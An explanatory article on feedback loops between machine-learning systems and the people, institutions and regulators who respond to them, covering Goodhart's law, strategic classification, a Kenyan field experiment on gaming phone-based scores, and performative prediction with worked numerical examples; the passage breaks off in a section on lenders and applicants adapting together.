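# Feedback loops between AI systems and the people, institutions and regulators around them

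## What a feedback loop around an AI system is

A feedback loop around an AI system is a cycle in which the system's outputs change how people or organisations behave, and their behaviour then changes the system or the rules it works under. Such loops form around credit scores, hiring software, video recommendations, route planners and chatbots. Developers usually build these systems with machine learning, fitting a model to records of past cases and assuming that future cases will resemble them. Using the system can make that assumption false, because the people it affects now have reasons to act differently. Economists and social scientists worried about this problem long before machine learning was common, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

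### Once round the loop with a loan model

In an invented example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot observe reliability directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. In the bank's records, applicants who had kept at least £2,000 in savings for three months repaid 96% of the time, and everyone else 88%. The bank trains a model on these records and uses it as a scoring rule, a procedure that turns what the bank observes about a person into a decision. For simplicity, the rule approves anyone with those savings.

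Applicants learn from refusal letters, brokers and online forums that the savings balance matters. Some cut their spending and save enough to get through a month without work. This is genuine improvement, because the underlying quality changes and the measure rises for the intended reason. Others borrow £2,000 from a cousin, leave it in the account for three months and return it once the loan arrives. This is gaming, which changes the measure but not the underlying quality, and on the application form it looks identical to improvement.

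Suppose that 700 of the next 1,000 borrowers are real savers, while 300 have padded their accounts and repay at the same rate as people without savings. The bank expected 960 loans to be repaid, but only 936 are. When it adds these loans to its records and retrains the model, the new model gives less weight to savings balances, even for people whose savings are real. The new records are also incomplete, because they cover only people the old model approved. The bank may then add another measurement, such as six months of spending, and applicants start to learn about that one too. With repeated retraining, the model may eventually stop changing or may continue to shift.

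A regulator then orders the bank to give every refused applicant specific reasons, perhaps because the rule favours people with well-off relatives. The bank complies, and the next round of applicants learns from those reasons more exactly what to change, so the regulator is now part of the loop too.

Padding may also become a norm, a shared expectation about what people do or ought to do. If brokers recommend it openly, applicants who once thought it dishonest may come to see it as part of applying. Suppose the bank can fund a fixed number of loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest balances. If everyone pads by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the same people get the loans, but every applicant has spent effort and money on padding. The bank also has to pay staff to check statements, because applicants would pad even more without the checks. An applicant who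 stops padding alone drops down the ranking. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. It is also a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all the parties than another they could have reached together, even though each responds sensibly to the others.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three ideas from the 1970s describe parts of this feedback loop. The best known comes from Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s he and a colleague tried to show that the public's demand for money was predictable. According to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, the attempt failed with the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973. In *Problems of monetary management*, Goodhart (1975) concluded more generally that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed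 upon it" for purposes of control. In his field, this happened because banks can invent a new kind of financial asset when the authorities try to control an existing one. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is broader. McIntyre (2000) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

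Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell's paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted as Campbell 2011). The paper states two laws. The first is that the more officials use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that the more they use it, the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell illustrates both with the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which corrupts the number. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including ones he may not have committed, which corrupts justice. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

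Economists used to predict the effects of a new policy from relationships they had estimated from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas objected that these relationships depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently under a different policy. According to a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, economists who accept this argument, known as the Lucas critique, consider it essential to model people's reactions to policy explicitly.

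The three ideas describe different effects in the bank example. Goodhart's law covers the savings balance losing its power to predict repayment. Campbell's second law also covers the damage to lending, as brokers charge to pad balances and people borrow from relatives to qualify for a bank loan. The Lucas critique requires neither a target nor cheating. If the bank raises its threshold to £3,000, it cannot use old records to work out how many people will qualify, because people consider the threshold when deciding how much to save. Writers often conflate the three. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that all of them began as specific claims, and that Goodhart's law has since been stretched so far that its meaning may be ambiguous. The popular version of Goodhart's law also leaves out genuine improvement, although a target that leads people to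 save more may be doing what the bank hoped.

### Who responds, and how fast

Applicants are only one of the parties that react. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) sort the responses into three channels in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. By "solipsistic" they mean building AI as if the world were a fixed source of data that does not react.

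The first channel is people. They change their tactics, as loan applicants do, but also their habits and skills. Students reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, and pilots who rely on the autopilot can lose some of their ability to fly. This channel therefore includes more than gaming, since these students and pilots aren't trying to beat a system. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital in which radiologists who trained with AI annotations confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI then learns from those confirmations. Errors that both the radiologists and the AI miss would never be recorded as errors in the data.

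The second channel runs through institutions, which are organisations that make decisions under rules, such as banks, employers, courts and conferences. When an employer starts screening applications with software, candidates rewrite their CVs, and recruiters may then adjust their criteria or the personnel department may change its procedures. Tax authorities that use algorithms to choose which returns to audit have had to revise how they choose them as taxpayers and their advisers adjusted.

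AI systems can also form feedback loops with other algorithms. Search-engine optimisation companies run tools that monitor each change in a search engine's ranking and work out how to exploit it, and the search company then changes the ranking again. Something similar could happen among lenders. If one bank's model starts refusing a certain group, those people apply elsewhere, and a rival's model then assesses a different pool of applicants from the one it was trained on.

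The three channels are a useful list of places to look, but the examples behind them are uneven. For instance, habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps of their surroundings, which is a change in people. Showing a complete loop would also require evidence that this change affects the navigation service's data or design, which Trivedi and colleagues assert but do not measure.

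The parties also change at different speeds. A developer can update a model in days, while skills, office routines, laws and norms take weeks, months or years to change. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts people, who learn from experience and from the norms others pass on to them, with AI systems, which can process vast datasets and modify their behaviour at an unprecedented rate. Institutions tend to respond late, but their responses last longer because they change the rules for everyone.

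A bank that retrains its model monthly will replace it about 24 times while a legislature spends two years on a bill, so a law that names a particular measurement may pass after the bank has stopped using it. If the model changes faster than applicants can tell each other how it works, ways of gaming it have little time to spread, but applicants also have little time to build up savings, which can take a year.

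### The train-test-deploy gap

Developers normally check a model by holding back some of the historical records, training on the rest and testing on the part held back. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. It cannot catch a response to the model, because every record, in both parts, dates from before the model was in use. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference the train-test-deploy gap and define it as

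Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here π is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do, and J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The first term is J in the world as the historical data show it, and the second is J in the world after others have responded to π. If performance is measured by repayment, the imaginary bank has a gap of 96 minus 93.6, or 2.4 percentage points. Holding back more of the old records for testing would not have revealed this gap.

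Trivedi and colleagues also argue that optimisation can be "self-undermining", meaning that a change which improves the score on historical data makes the deployed result worse. They split the effect of such a change into two parts. The direct effect is what the system gains from exploiting a pattern more fully if no one else changes their behaviour. The indirect effect is the sum, over all the other parties, of how far each one shifts its behaviour multiplied by how much that shift helps or hurts the system. If the bank gives the savings balance more weight, it fits the old records better but also makes padding more worthwhile. Once the indirect loss exceeds the direct gain, the bank would have done better with a cruder model.

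The derivation is most open to challenge in its assumption that other people's adaptations harm whoever deployed the system. If the 300 padders had built real cushions and repaid like the other savers, the gap would have been zero. If the rule had made borrowers in general more careful with money, the gap would have been negative, and the bank would have done better than its records predicted. The size and sign of the gap therefore have to be determined for each case. The further claim that more capable systems will provoke sharper responses is plausible, but it rests on argument and analogies with financial markets.

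Performance can fall after deployment without a feedback loop, because data change for many reasons. Engineers speak of "drift" when the cases a model is used on move away from those it was trained on. In a recession, for example, more borrowers default whatever model the bank uses. Padding is a self-caused shift, a change in the data or environment that results from the system's own deployment (the technical term is endogenous non-stationarity). A shift is self-caused if it would not have happened had the bank never deployed the model. The bank can't tell this from its monitoring, since a falling repayment rate looks the same on a chart either way. Comparing the bank with a similar lender that ignores savings balances might help, because that lender's applicants live through the same recession and have no reason to pad.

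The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on fresh data is a reasonable way to catch up with ordinary drift, but if the model itself caused the shift, retraining gives people something new to respond to. The two kinds of change can also reinforce each other. A recession, for example, leaves more people short of savings and so more tempted to borrow some.

### Human-AI coevolution

A separate group, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), came to these loops from the study of complex systems. Their paper *Human-AI Coevolution*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, proposes a new field to study how people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Its main case is the recommender, a system that suggests videos, products, routes or contacts. Users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into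 the next round of training.

Technology and society have always shaped each other, and librarians and television advertisers steered people's choices well before computers did. Pedreschi and colleagues accept this and name five things that AI recommenders have magnified. Recommenders are pervasive across online platforms. They are persuasive, because data on individual choices let them personalise. Their suggestions and people's reactions leave a lasting record, which the paper calls traceability. Companies can retrain them quickly and with little human oversight. The large number of interactions between users and items also makes the system more complex.

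Most of these are differences of degree. Traceability looks like the most important for a feedback loop, because it supplies the data for retraining. A streaming service records to the minute when a viewer stops watching, while a librarian who recommends a novel seldom learns whether the reader finished it. The list fits a loan model less well. Most people encounter one only a few times in their lives, and they respond to it because they want the money, whereas a recommender can change the behaviour of someone who never thinks about it or tries to influence it.

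The programme's other concern is outcomes that no individual chose. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The detour made sense for each driver, but together they blocked the streets so badly that residents could not get out of their driveways. Travel times on those streets then became part of the data the apps used for their next recommendations.

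Tracing such a loop in full requires records, for each turn, of what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outside researchers usually have only people's choices, without the recommendations that came before them or how often the platform retrains. A later review, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), still finds no comprehensive understanding of how these loops work or what they do in the long run, and recommends measuring their effects at every retraining.

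## How people change their behaviour to suit a scoring system

The applicants who padded their savings accounts had, in effect, decided that the loan was worth the trouble of borrowing £2,000 from a cousin. Computer scientists call the study of such decisions, and of how institutions should plan for them, strategic classification. The theory helps to show who bears the burden when an institution protects itself against gaming. Experiments with phone users in Kenya and music listeners online have since tested how real people respond to scoring systems.

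### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of how people adapt to a scoring system. It starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy hundreds and never open them.

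The model is a game in two moves. The institution begins by publishing a rule that accepts some sets of measurements and rejects others. Each person, whose measurements are x, then decides whether to change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). Someone who would otherwise face rejection moves to the cheapest acceptable x′ if

benefit of acceptance > c(x, x′)

and stays put if not. The institution knows the costs, so it can work out in advance where everyone will end up under any given rule. It then chooses the rule that will produce the most correct decisions after people have moved. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

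In this model, a decision is correct if it fits the person's original measurements, so every change counts as gaming. That is reasonable when someone buys books and never reads them, but not when a pupil starts to study harder.

Finding the best rule can be easy or practically impossible, depending on the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where c(x, x′) is a number assigned to the new position minus a number assigned to the old one, or zero if the result is negative. Everyone then aims for the same acceptable position, the one with the lowest cost, so the institution mainly has to decide how high that cost should be. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses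 the same game and still describes the overall best rule as computationally intractable.

### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

Suppose a lender scores its applicants, and people with a true score of at least 650 are good risks. Suppose also that every applicant thinks acceptance is worth the trouble of faking up to 50 points, but no more. If the lender sets its cut-off at 650, everyone with a true score of 600 or more will pass.

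The lender can restore its accuracy by raising the cut-off to 700. Only people with true scores of 650 or more will then find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, and they are exactly the people the lender wants. But an applicant with a true score of 650 has to spend 50 on faking, and one with 690 has to spend 10. An applicant with 690 who refuses to fake doesn't get the loan.

The table shows what happens with 200 applicants, one at each whole-number score from 550 to 749.

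| Cut-off | Lowest true score that passes | Bad risks accepted | Spent on faking by bad risks | Spent on faking by good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 600 | 50 | 1,275 | 0 |
| 675 | 625 | 25 | 950 | 325 |
| 700 | 650 | 0 | 0 | 1,275 |

In this example, applicants spend a total of 1,275 on faking, whichever cut-off the lender chooses. Raising the cut-off shifts that cost from applicants who are bad risks to those who are good risks.

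Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use the term "social burden" for the effort and expense that fall on qualified people. They prove that any increase in the institution's utility also increases social burden. Earlier researchers had mostly treated a more conservative cut-off as a technical fix for gaming, but this result shows that the fix places a burden on the people being assessed.

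Milli and colleagues also show that disadvantaged groups can suffer more of the harm. Suppose one group of applicants has to pay 2 for each faked point, perhaps because they have no well-off relatives to borrow from. They can afford to fake only 25 points, so at a cut-off of 700 the lender turns away everyone in that group with a true score between 650 and 674. These people are all good risks, and applicants from the other group with the same true scores get loans.

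Social burden doesn't count what unqualified people spend, or the harm that bad loans do to borrowers who can't repay them. It also leaves out the higher interest that a lender may charge everyone if it accepts 50 bad risks. The result still shows that an institution can't judge a defence against gaming by its own accuracy alone.

### Making real effort the cheaper option

The lender could also make faking more expensive, for example by checking bank statements. If each faked point costs 5, applicants can fake at most 10 points. A cut-off of 660 is then enough to keep out the bad risks, and the good ones spend 275 in total instead of 1,275.

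Making scores harder to fake has a further advantage if people can raise their true scores. Suppose raising a true score by one point takes 3 units of effort or money. If faking a point takes 1 unit, applicants will fake points instead of improving. If faking a point takes 5 units, improving takes less, and the lender can leave its cut-off at 650. Applicants with true scores from 634 to 649 will then improve enough to reach 650, and the lender will be right to accept them. But Hardt and colleagues' definition counts these acceptances as mistakes, because the applicants' original scores were too low.

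Economists ask which activity a scoring rule makes most worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied when a rule leads people to invest real effort. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018, revised 2023) describes one approach, which is to use only measures that themselves affect the outcome. An exam can be such a measure, because students who want a better mark may study and learn something general. The number of books in a student's home doesn't affect learning if nobody reads them.

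But an institution that uses only such measures may predict less accurately. A school that ignores the books a family owns loses information about pupils whose parents bought them before hearing of the rule. An exam also encourages learning only as long as learning is easier than cheating, so an institution choosing a measure has to consider how hard it is to fake.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

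All of this depends on how much effort gaming takes. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But they assumed how much effort spammers would need and simulated their reactions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the latest version of the Kenyan study, measures that effort in a field experiment and then tests the resulting rules on people with money at stake.

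The researchers modelled their experiment on digital credit, small loans that lenders approve by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Working with the Busara Center in Nairobi, the team built an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. They expected about 1,200 subjects when they registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, but a larger budget later allowed them to recruit 1,557.

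Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app instead paid people according to its predictions about them, such as whether they had a high income or would do well on a reasoning test.

In the first stage, participants received a flat payment in some weeks, so the researchers could record how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

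The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd² US cents, so each extra text or call takes more effort than the one before. A person who earns β cents per unit keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it earns, at d = β/c. They estimated c at about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. Under the model, a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

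Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

Much of the damage from gaming a score comes from differences in how much people do it. If everyone sent ten more texts, a lender that counts texts could subtract ten from each total and lose no information. But if some people send fifty more and others send no extra texts, the count partly measures who is good at gaming the score.

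The standard rule in the experiment used LASSO, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors. It chose its weights to fit people's normal behaviour. The "strategy-robust" rule chose them to fit the behaviour that the researchers expected once people responded. For a single behaviour x, where y is the correct payment and α is a constant, the two calculations are

standard: minimise the average of (y − α − βx)²

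robust: minimise the average of (y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The extra term β/c is the response worked out above. The term is large when an easily changed behaviour has a large weight, and it also adds noise because c varies between people. The calculation therefore tends to shift weight towards behaviours that are harder to change.

The standard rule for predicting income added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents for each call made, but deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It dropped texts received and used evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

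In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and whether participants could see it. Participants who couldn't see the rule knew only what the app was meant to predict. The others were shown the formula and a calculator with sliders, which they could use to try out different amounts of calling and texting.

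The next table shows the typical difference (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the characteristics it tried to predict.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule, so switching rules removed 59% of the increase. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with its own secret version. The 2023 version of the paper gave lower figures: 17% for disclosing the standard rule, 6% for disclosing the robust rule, and less than 8% for moving from the secret standard rule to the disclosed robust rule.

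Among the disclosed rules, the robust one had a clear advantage across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495). Phone use predicted people's characteristics only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation in income and in reasoning scores. A lender with better data might see a different effect.

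Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give two more reasons to be careful with the 23% in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They chose characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare, and they added this criterion after registering their plan. As they acknowledge, the criterion favours cases that are sensitive to manipulation, so the average loss elsewhere may be smaller.

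They also repeated the analysis using only people whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in a rule. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error was higher when it was secret, at $5.12, although that estimate is very imprecise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust rules help once people know the formula than of exactly how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

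Finally, the setting left little room for genuine improvement. Making more phone calls for a week doesn't turn someone into a high earner, so nearly any response to the formula would be gaming. Disclosing a rule that rewarded saving or studying could do less harm, or even help.

### When people want the system to understand them

A loan applicant wants to be approved, whether or not that is the right decision. A music app user usually wants the app to get their taste right, but may still behave differently because of what they think it is tracking. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with their own music player in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed results from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

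Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random, so any differences in behaviour couldn't have come from the recommendations. The researchers varied only what they told people. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no new information.

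Listeners told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Listeners given no new information fell in between. The prospect of personal recommendations led listeners to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and make 6.9 more clicks on the other controls. They also spent less time on each song, as one would expect if they were giving up some enjoyment to teach the system.

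Participants' attempts to do what they thought the researchers wanted can't easily explain all the results. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read it used fewer of them. Also, nobody told participants that the researchers were counting clicks on the other controls.

If people rate songs to improve their future recommendations, then learning that ratings matter should have a bigger effect on those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two kinds of message reinforced each other in this way. They suggest that people may already assume, from using other apps, that likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. That is plausible, but it means the experiment is stronger evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour than that people are planning ahead.

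The survey afterwards provides some evidence of planning. One participant wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, in case the app played too many similar ones. Some kept separate YouTube accounts so that links from friends wouldn't affect their recommendations. About 47% of participants described similar behaviour on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These shares are rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the results varied a lot over ten attempts.

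This behaviour isn't necessarily bad for the platform, but it makes the data harder to interpret. The Blink-182 listener was trying to help the app find the right music, although the app would also have wrongly recorded that they liked that song. If likes increase after a company changes its algorithm, users may be enjoying the new recommendations more, or they may be working harder to correct them.

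### Whether to disclose a rule

Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, and the Kenyan results suggest this can work. When participants knew only what the app was trying to predict, they often guessed wrong about how to influence it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Uncertainty may also discourage people who dislike risk from trying, because their effort could earn them nothing.

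Keeping scoring rules secret is less effective against people who can test the system repeatedly. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards. He worked out how its algorithm approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules can also leak, and that outsiders can often infer them from an institution's decisions. An ordinary borrower who applies once can't experiment in this way, so secrecy may give an advantage to the people most determined to game the system.

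Keeping the scoring system secret also makes genuine improvement harder. A loan applicant who would gladly save more to qualify can't do so without knowing that savings matter. People still react to a system when its owner won't explain it. The music listeners who received no new information still seem to have assumed that likes counted, and acted accordingly.

The law also limits how secret a scoring rule can be. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. An institution that may eventually have to explain its rule has good reason to design one that still works when people know how it operates.

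The strategy-robust approach requires estimates of how easily people can change each measure, and getting them from a field experiment is expensive. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including some experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The correlation between these predictions and the experimental estimates was only 0.30. In simulations, rules based on their answers still predicted income much better than the standard rule did, but predicted reasoning scores only about as well.

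Dropping every measure that people can manipulate is easier, but it discards useful information and can leave too little to make a prediction with. The experiment used rules with at most three behaviours, which participants could read on a small phone screen. Explaining a model with thousands of inputs would be much harder, and so would measuring how difficult each input is to manipulate.

The case for secrecy is strongest for systems like spam filters, whose operators gain nothing from helping the people trying to get through. A lender has more reason to disclose what it measures, because some of the people who learn its rule will become better borrowers. Before disclosing, it needs to check how easily people can fake those measures and how much its defences will burden the applicants it wants to accept.

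## What happens when the system is retrained on the changed behaviour

One-shot models of gaming end once applicants have responded to a lender's rule, but the lender will usually retrain on that response, and applicants will then respond again. Theorists have worked out the conditions under which this process settles. They have also found that the lender can settle on a model that looks best on all the data it has, even though another model would serve it better.

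### A model that changes its own data

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and therefore the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose that a published forecast of 40% for a candidate would bring out enough worried supporters to give her 46%, while a forecast of 60% would make them complacent and leave her with 54%. Some forecast between 40% and 60% must then match the result it produces.

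In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, machine learning's first general theory of this problem. It studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I promise", which performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

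Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as the weight a lender gives to savings. Performative prediction replaces the usual fixed distribution of data with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that appear after someone deploys the model with settings θ. Risk(θ, D) is that model's average loss, or error, on data D. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ matters twice, because it determines both the predictions and the data.

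A stable point is a model θ_S that has the lowest risk on the data it causes itself, so retraining no longer changes it:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ

A performative optimum is a model θ_O with the lowest performative risk:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A lender can check that its model is stable by comparing it with other models on the data it already has. It would need more than this to check that the model is optimal, because it would need to know how each of the other models would perform on the data produced by using that model, and it can't observe those data without deploying it.

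The basic theory also leaves out memory. People respond to each model as if it were the first one they had met.

### A worked example

Imagine a streaming service that has to decide how heavily to promote documentaries. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and brings in zθ, where z measures viewers' interest. The loss is therefore

θ²/2 − zθ

and a negative loss is a profit. Promotion also makes people more interested in documentaries, so the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ.

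The loss on the service's records is lowest when θ equals the average of z in those records. The service starts with no promotion, and its records show an average interest of 1, so training on them gives θ = 1. That much promotion raises average interest to 1.25, so the next round of training gives θ = 1.25, and the one after that gives θ = 1.3125. Over further rounds, θ converges to the stable point, 4/3, where average interest is also 4/3 and the service makes a profit of about 0.89.

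To find the optimum, put the viewers' response into the loss before minimising it:

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ

This is lowest at θ = 2, where the profit is 1. Retraining never reaches that point. On the records from the stable point, a promotion level of 2 appears to earn only 0.67, because those records come from viewers who saw less promotion. Even if the service started at 2, retraining would move it away. Based on the new records, cutting promotion to 1.5 would appear to raise the profit to about 1.13, but interest would then fall and the profit would be 0.94. This happens because each round of retraining fits the response to the previous model, without accounting for the response that the new model will produce.

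Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts to make the same point. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the replacement's loss on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the effect of moving people to new behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For the streaming service, moving from 4/3 to 2 raises the loss on today's data by 0.22, but steering lowers it by 0.33. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point never give a reason to change the model that produced them.

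"Optimal" here means best for whoever deploys the model. The arithmetic would be the same if the service promoted online gambling, but viewers might then be better off if it stayed at the stable point. The stable and optimal points differ because the service earns more when interest is higher, and so has a reason to raise it. If its only aim were to predict average interest accurately, 4/3 would be both stable and optimal.

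How much a company can gain by steering depends on how much it can change people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this, performative power, as the largest average change in users' data that a company could cause with the actions open to it. In a simple model of gaming, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A small lender in a crowded market may therefore have little power to change how applicants behave.

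### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is roughly how far the average data point must move to turn one set into the other. γ describes how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, so a large γ means the data firmly determine the best model. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and with it the model that training selects. Retraining settles if people's response is weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the model.

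In the streaming example, ε is 0.25 and γ and β are both 1. By the theorem, each round also multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is a quarter here. The distances are 4/3, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/48, each a quarter of the one before.

Suppose viewers responded five times as strongly, so that average interest was 1 + 1.25θ. Retraining would then give levels of 1, 2.25 and 3.81, and they would keep rising. If viewers disliked promotion just as strongly, so that average interest was 1 − 1.25θ, retraining would give 1, −0.25, 1.31 and −0.64, swinging further each time. (A negative level would mean hiding documentaries.) Route planners face this second kind of response, because sending more drivers down a quiet road makes it busier.

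The theorem requires a loss with a single well-defined lowest point, which large neural networks generally don't have. Later researchers have relaxed this condition by measuring how data respond to a model's predictions rather than to its internal settings. Others have extended the result to several competing institutions and to generative models that train on their own output. These generative models stabilise if a small enough share of their training data comes from earlier models.

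The theory fits loan applicants less well. In the standard model of gaming, an applicant either fakes just enough to reach the cut-off or does nothing, so a small change in the rule can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining still converges if everyone responds this way, under natural conditions on the costs of gaming. But Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues found that stable points cease to exist if some fraction of applicants don't respond at all. This makes the theory a poor guide to real lending, where a few people may ignore the rule. The researchers proposed adding random variation to the modelled responses, which smooths out the jumps and gives more robust conclusions about stability.

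A strong response also makes it harder to know how reliable a stable model is. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies a method that gives a set of possible outcomes for each case, with a guarantee that the set will contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. A lender could always meet this guarantee by answering "will repay or default", so the method is useful only if it sometimes rules out an outcome.

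Their measure of sensitivity, L, is an upper bound on how much a change in the model can alter the probability of any event. In their lending example, L is the effect of receiving a loan on a person's chance of repaying, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points and that density is 5, L is 0.5. The amount of data needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so this lender needs about four times as much as it would if nobody responded. If L were 0.9, it would need about 100 times as much. Once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee a useful result in every possible environment, however much data is available. This result describes the worst case, so a particular lender with an L of 1 or more may still have an easier problem.

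### Lenders and applicants who adapt together

The basic theory treats people's response as a fixed function of the model. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) instead models a population of lenders and a population of applicants that both change their behaviour over time.

Lenders can be lenient or strict. Good applicants, who would repay anyway, can do nothing or spend money on raising their scores further. Bad applicants can fake a better score or improve enough to repay. A repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 50. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, while faking costs 1 and any real improvement costs 5. Half of the applicants are good.

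The table gives the lenders' decisions in the default version, where lenient lenders can't detect faking.

| Lender | Good, does nothing | Good, spends extra | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Strict | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

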